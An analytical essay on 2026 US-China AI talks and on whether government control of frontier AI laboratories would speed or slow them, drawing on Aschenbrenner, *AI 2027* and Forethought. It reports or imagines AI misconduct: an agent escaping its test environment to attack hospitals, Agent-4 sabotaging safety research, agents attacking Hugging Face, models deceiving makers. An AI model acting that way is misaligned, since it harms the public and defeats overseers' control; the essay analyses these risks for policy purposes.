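Chinese officials responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. On 14 September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector.

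They objected mainly to the chip controls Amodei had attached to the slowdown and to his warning that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. The controls give Beijing reason to think the slowdown is meant to keep China behind, which makes them hard to combine with the cooperation he also wants from China.

Chinese leaders worry about AI, though often about different dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote the day before Guo spoke that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. Industry minister Li Lecheng said in March that AI must remain under people's control. Control can mean stopping an agent from escaping its test environment or stopping a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party, and Chinese rules have so far concentrated on the second.

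*Китай отговори*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, describes Beijing as treating domestic safety rules and international competition as separate matters, regulating its own companies strictly but unwilling to accept outside limits on development. These reactions came from officials and state media. The major Chinese laboratories do not appear to have taken a public position on the American proposals. Endorsing Amodei's plan would have meant siding with a man their government had just accused of fearmongering.

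### Would Beijing accept a slower laboratory?

Beijing's likely response depends on what the laboratory held back. A hypothetical company in Hangzhou could slow down in three ways.

- It could postpone the pre-training of its next model by six weeks while it kept selling the current one. Factories and government offices would notice nothing, and officials would have little reason to object.
- It could withdraw a model that hospitals and factories already used. This would conflict directly with AI Plus, and officials would probably press it to restore the service or help a competitor take over its customers.
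- It could join an international pause organised by American companies. Officials would probably see this as a political act, and might stop it even if the pause itself were short.

The first kind resembles Anthropic's delay in November. Beijing might accept it more easily than Washington would, because its targets are about adoption. A Chinese laboratory that wanted more time for safety tests could also blame a shortage of chips, an excuse American laboratories lack, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that was the real reason. Some safety delays may therefore already have happened unreported.

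The Chinese state has invested heavily in self-reliance, so it would be less patient with a slowdown at a laboratory that served as the showcase for Huawei's chips. It might also become less patient if a Chinese laboratory came close to overtaking the Americans, because a delay could then do more harm to China's prestige. At present, though, the economic goals in China's plans give its officials less reason to hurry a single laboratory than the goal of "dominance" gives American officials.

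### From the May talks to the September summit

If neither country wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. In May 2026 China and the United States held their first official AI talks since 2024, according to a wire report carried by EdexLive. On 20 September Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York ahead of that month's summit. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

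Trump and Xi adopted the idea at the summit in Washington later that week. They created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same in official correspondence. The American name is therefore not evidence that the two governments have discussed a system far more capable than people.

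An incident channel could be useful even if it did not affect the pace of research. For example, an AI agent might escape during a test at a Chinese laboratory and begin attacking American hospital networks. American officials might mistake the attack for a military operation and retaliate if they had no warning. Through the channel, a Chinese official could explain within the hour what had happened and share details that would help stop the agent.

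The channel only helps if both governments use it, and they might not. Reporting an escaped agent would mean admitting a failure, perhaps revealing how advanced the government's systems were, and giving the other side an argument for restricting its companies. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

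### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the dialogue would probably include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing testing methods could help each side judge whether the other's safety claims were credible.

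The main result was narrower. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

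In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in its written summary. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military decisions but has a weaker basis, since it rests mainly on one official's television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do, since an officer who approves 500 targets an hour from a machine's list is involved in each decision but has little control over it.

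BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on minimum standards for AI safety. Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks supports that claim, so it deserves little weight.

| Subject | Kind of decision | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | None, because they come after a failure | Agreed in September, with details still to settle |
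| Testing models before release | Release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Use | Announced by Bessent, with no written text |
| Speed of training or automated research | Pace | No announced agreement |

Both governments also showed little intention of slowing down. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military agreement was unrelated to competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the summit, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For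 All'* (2026).

In public, Xi has been more open to common rules. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that developing AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Common rules would help China partly because it is behind, and his support for them does not show that he would accept a limit on how fast Chinese laboratories train models.

### Why the two sides would want different slowdowns

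Even if both governments wanted to slow down, they would disagree about how. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and both countries agree to halve their speed. Chinese laboratories would then need 12 months instead of six to reach today's American level, so Beijing would have reason to see the agreement as a way of holding China back.

A cap on AI capability would instead erase the American lead. If both sides agreed to stop at a certain level, the American laboratories would get there first and wait, and the Chinese ones would catch up six months later. China would lose nothing by agreeing. OpenAI's plan to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence would have this effect if China joined, at least until the companies showed they could control the next level.

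Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fall between these two. If both countries observed it, it would delay them about equally and leave the lead roughly unchanged. It would, however, hold back the Americans more if their models were better at speeding up research. That might make the rule easier for Beijing to accept, but it would also give American officials who care mainly about the lead a reason to refuse it.

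## Would a laboratory under state control be less cautious?

Under nationalization, officials rather than private managers would decide when a frontier laboratory trains its next model. A state that took over a laboratory to beat a rival would probably be less cautious than the managers it replaced, but one that stepped in after an accident might be more cautious. No government has openly taken over a frontier laboratory, so the evidence comes mainly from imagined scenarios and the milder controls that Washington already uses.

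### Aschenbrenner's Project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who favours racing China, predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He set out the prediction in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, one of a series of essays. He expects events to unfold roughly like this:

1. AI systems do something that frightens officials, such as hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons.
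2. The leading laboratories merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and power.
3. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, where they accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.
4. AI systems automate AI research, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Aschenbrenner does not think the government has to own the companies. The laboratories could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. In either case he would put the project under a government chain of command, because he thinks no chief executive should have sole control over something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

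Aschenbrenner describes the decision about pace as a dilemma. In his scenario, safety tests give ambiguous results, and delaying the next training run by three months would make the researchers more confident. But intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model's weights and is speeding ahead. He argues that start-ups under commercial pressure would choose worse than the government, but he is not confident that the government would choose well, and he doesn't say what the project should do.

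The job Aschenbrenner gives the project's leader is "to build AGI, and to build it fast". A leader with those instructions could accept a three-month delay with a nine-month lead over China, but would find it very hard to justify with a four-month lead. Aschenbrenner does want some outside control, and suggests that the Senate confirm the main officials, since Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

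Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but by early December 2026 the federal government had taken a different route. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the White House Accord left each company in charge of its own pace. After falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to exclude the company rather than absorb it. Aschenbrenner's prediction about the public mood was more accurate, since the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed senior officials in April.

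### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed fictional account of how a government might gain control of a laboratory. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings that split at a single decision.

| Month in the story | What the government does | Who decides the pace |
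|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The president rejects nationalization and adds security rules to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. China steals the company's best model anyway. | OpenBrain |
| May 2027 | The contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. | OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | The White House has OpenBrain's staff wiretapped and plans how it could give the company its competitors' data centres. | OpenBrain, in a close partnership with the White House |
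| October 2027 | Officials and company leaders form a joint Oversight Committee. | The committee |

By October, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is doing most of the company's research. Safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work and ask the committee to stop using it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Two changed votes would reverse either result, so the scenario does not predict that state control leads to recklessness. It does include a bias towards speed because, according to the summary on its website, the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

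In the ending where the committee keeps going, China later offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The AI systems eventually kill almost everyone.

In the slower ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent system. The new system speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close five competitors' AI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which gives it five times DeepCent's computing power. The competitors' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project. State control therefore makes the slowdown easier to sustain, because no private company could have taken its competitors' chips.

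The committee votes to slow down partly because of public anger, which begins when a whistleblower gives the safety researchers' memo to the New York Times. The government had tried to prevent this kind of leak. When it introduced security clearances in May, OpenBrain sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety for fear they would become whistleblowers.

Several things have turned out differently.

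- **No single leader.** OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its competitors. *AI 2027*'s picture of one dominant laboratory no longer fitted by the start of 2026, when a few companies were competing for the lead, as a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, notes. It gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind.
- **China has not merged its laboratories.** In the story, China begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. In reality, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others still compete, and Beijing steers them through incentives and rules.
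- **Laboratories slowed down without a committee.** OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, and OpenAI published a report on its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. In the story, the public learns that something is wrong only from a leak.

### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization would not require the state to buy or seize a laboratory. *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses in a reply to a reader that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

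The analyst who wrote The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in June 2026 thinks soft nationalization has already begun in the United States. The article describes a gradual path:

1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and let the government test their systems.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials get a say over some training runs and releases, and over who may use the riskiest abilities.
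3. **Operational integration.** Laboratories do classified work, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority on computing power.
4. **Hard nationalization.** The state takes over, but only after a crisis or if the milder measures fail.

The June export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a form of conditional permission that applied only to releases. The Cairo Review's analyst says the main question now is who has the authority to decide that a model is safe enough to release.

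Contracts and security rules would probably slow research before they sped it up. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 250 of them foreign nationals who cannot get a clearance, and it signs a contract like OpenBrain's. It would lose a quarter of its research staff within months. Officials would have slowed its research unintentionally, and the laboratory would have fewer people to check its models.

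A government that took over a laboratory would probably run it according to its reason for stepping in. The Cairo Review article names four events that could push Washington towards operational integration or further, and officials' aims would depend on which one occurred.

| Event | What officials would probably want | Likely effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold | Control over who can use it | Slower if they also fear the next model |
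| Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability | Inspections and advance notice | Slightly slower |
| The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Guaranteed access and the power to override the company | Faster, or at least no delays |
| China makes a breakthrough | Better models as soon as possible | Faster |

### The nationalization debate of 2026

People who called for state control in 2026 had very different reasons, and few were mainly concerned with the pace of research.

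Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes proposals motivated by money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump officials reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of their profits. The administration had already bought a stake in the chip maker Intel. In September, though, the Pentagon's Emil Michael urged the administration to reject stakes in AI companies, according to BOL News.

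A large shareholding could make a government less patient with delays. If it owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, and a postponed training run cut the share price by 5%, the government's stake would lose $25 billion. The loss would be small next to the federal budget, but officials would have to explain it to voters who had been promised a share of the profits.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the left that the government should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing, because a few untrustworthy "oligarchs" should not control a dangerous technology that threatens jobs and freedom. He criticises a draft bill promoted by Anthropic under which, in his account, regulators would block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

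Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act to put the companies under public ownership. The act no longer lets the president requisition companies, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so his plan would need a new law and probably a constitutional amendment. It would also give the Trump administration control of the companies, and that administration's Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI than Anthropic did. Public ownership would satisfy Ackerman only if the public also controlled the officials in charge.

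Thierer opposes both outright state ownership and softer versions such as equity stakes. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, whereas government owners would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes or general regulations. If he is right that state control stifles innovation, it would not deliver the speed that some of its supporters want. It would not necessarily make laboratories more cautious either, because a badly run project can be both slow and careless.

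According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, accused Anthropic and OpenAI in comments to CNBC in September of suddenly favouring government intervention because they wanted to escape legal liability, for example over copyright, and needed financial security. He predicted that many of Palantir's customers would sue the two companies unless the government nationalized them.

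Karp's explanation is weak. Il Foglio points out that Amodei and Altman have asked for regulation and international coordination, and that neither has mentioned nationalization. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion from investors in November, so it had little need of a rescue. Karp's book, *The Technological Republic*, calls for a partnership between the state and the software industry. The dispute has also reached Italy, where the Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI.

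Fortune (2026) reported in July that people inside the laboratories were asking for something narrower than state control. They wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would apply to every company at once, with verification that each had really slowed down. The state could provide this without owning a laboratory.

| Who | What they want from the state | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China commission, 2024 | A funded crash programme | Speed |
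| Aschenbrenner | A national project under government command | Speed, security and safety together |
| Laboratory staff, in Fortune's account | Common rules and verification | Safety |
| Ackerman | Seizure without compensation | Taking power from the companies' owners |
| Thierer | No ownership or stakes | Competition and innovation |

### Why state control might allow more caution

A single national project would have no commercial rivals at home. Suppose laboratory A is four months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of laboratory B, another American company. If A stops for three months to test its model, B ends up two months ahead of it, so A's managers will probably keep going. If the government merges A and B, the same pause cuts the merged project's lead over China from four months to one, but no American competitor gains from it. Aschenbrenner makes this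 argument when he writes that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead". Antitrust law makes it risky for separate companies to coordinate in this way.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest published analysis of the idea. It argues that one project would mean less racing at home, but that the benefit would be smaller than the example suggests. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other. A merger would also remove the reasons separate companies have to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Most importantly, a government could get much of the same effect by regulating several companies. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for instance, would stop A and B for the same number of days and leave both in private hands.

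Better security is another possible advantage, because a laboratory whose work is stolen may lose the lead that gives it time for safety. The report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If that is true, private companies need help that only a state can provide, such as intelligence about spies and physical protection for data centres.

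Forethought's researchers think a single project would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, and they aren't sure which effect would be larger. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could give several companies the same security help, or require them to meet the same standard.

State control could also make it easier to reach an agreement with China. Only governments can sign a treaty, and a president who commanded the country's one AGI project could stop it with an order, whereas today he would need a new law or the consent of several companies. Kokotajlo has since worked on a scenario in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about AI research to avoid a race, according to Lawfare. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence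 over perhaps a decade. It relies on several companies in several countries, so its supporters do not think a single national project is necessary.

### Why state control might allow less

A government project would probably keep the aim that persuaded Congress to fund it. Forethought's researchers warn that if officials centralize AI development to beat China, they may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if centralizing gives them a longer lead. The amount of lead officials are willing to give up can therefore matter more than its size. For example, a project nine months ahead whose leaders insist on staying at least eight months ahead would have one month for extra safety work, while companies four months ahead would have three if the law accepted a one-month lead.

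Military aims would add to this. If the armed forces planned operations around the next model, commanders would treat a delay as a gap in the country's defences. In September, when the Pentagon was only a customer, Pentagon official Cameron Stanley likened slowing down to disarmament. Under state control, officials with his view could set the training schedule.

China would also respond. Forethought's researchers expect that it might centralize its own laboratories, try harder to steal model weights or even blockade Taiwan. Any of these would give American officials another reason to hurry, and the pooled chips might not lengthen the American lead at all.

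Secrecy would make it harder for anyone to object. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement, OpenAI published its own account, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour. If the attack had come from a classified military project, the government might have kept this secret, and Amodei could not have cited it when he asked the industry to slow down. Private laboratories hide a great deal too, as Anthropic's redactions show. But their staff can usually quit and criticise them in public, while people with security clearances can go to prison for revealing classified information.

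Forethought's researchers argue that a merger would also leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Today a researcher at Google can notice a flaw in an OpenAI model and has good reason to publish it. They worry most about a small group using the project to seize power, so their best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralizing would be harmful overall. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that higher estimates of the risks from AI takeover or the spread of dangerous technology could change their conclusion.

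Supporters of state control have a good argument that it would be more legitimate, since nobody elected Altman or Amodei, whereas a president answers to voters, Congress and the courts. But accountability makes a project cautious only if those people want caution. Trump has called the dangers of AI a hoax, and under his command a state laboratory would probably be less careful than Anthropic is now. Under a president who feared losing control of AI, it could be more careful than any private company can be.

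Good design could reduce these dangers. Forethought's researchers suggest limiting a central project to pre-training and safety tests and making it share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. They also suggest keeping several companies but requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is one early attempt to work out the details, and it assumes that the government already controls the project directly. But officials with the power to create such a project could later remove its safeguards.

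### Could a state run a laboratory without its staff?

Researchers can resist a government takeover of their laboratory by resigning, which limits what a takeover can achieve today. Automation could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that a chief executive who used superintelligence to overthrow the government would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would already do most of their work. A government that had seized the laboratory would not need their cooperation either.

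The number of researchers who must refuse to slow a laboratory down depends on how many it needs. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers. If it needs 900 of them to keep its normal pace, it slows down once more than 100 refuse. If automation cuts the number it needs to 100, more than 900 must refuse, because officials could keep the pace with only the most willing tenth of the staff.

*AI 2027* describes a version of this. OpenBrain loses the safety sympathisers in May 2027, which does it little harm because AI already does so much of the research. The remaining staff still have political influence, even after most of them can no longer contribute usefully. In October, the White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after they protest, perhaps because a public revolt by the people who know the system best would embarrass any government.

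AI cannot yet replace the staff. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, but people supervised the work, and OpenAI's agents still often needed human help. If a government seized either company this winter and most of the researchers left, the government could not keep up the pace of research.

The state could still use what the company had already built. It could take the data centres, power supply and computing hardware, which frontier laboratories own on an industrial scale, as jhallard observes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* It could also copy the model's weights, and a fairly small team could keep a finished model running. The staff's refusal therefore protects decisions about the pace of research much better than decisions about how existing models are used.

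That protection may not last long. Claude's share of research leadership rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August. At that rate, Claude would lead all of Anthropic's measured research by about February 2028, within the period when Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over. This linear forecast is crude, since the remaining tasks are probably the hardest. People would also still supervise the research, but supervising it takes fewer people than doing it, and officials could choose supervisors who agreed with them.

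The models could also refuse to do what the government asks. Claude has declined some government requests, and Anthropic trains it to follow the company's own rules. If a seized laboratory relied on Claude for research that Claude had been trained to avoid, officials would have to retrain it, which for now takes skilled researchers.

A state that wanted to be careful would need its laboratory's staff much more than one that wanted only speed. AI systems can already do a large part of the work of making models more capable, but the people who leave in protest are likely to include those best able to tell whether a model is deceiving its makers. In the cautious ending of *AI 2027*, the committee slows down and then brings in dozens more safety researchers, because OpenBrain has only about ten.
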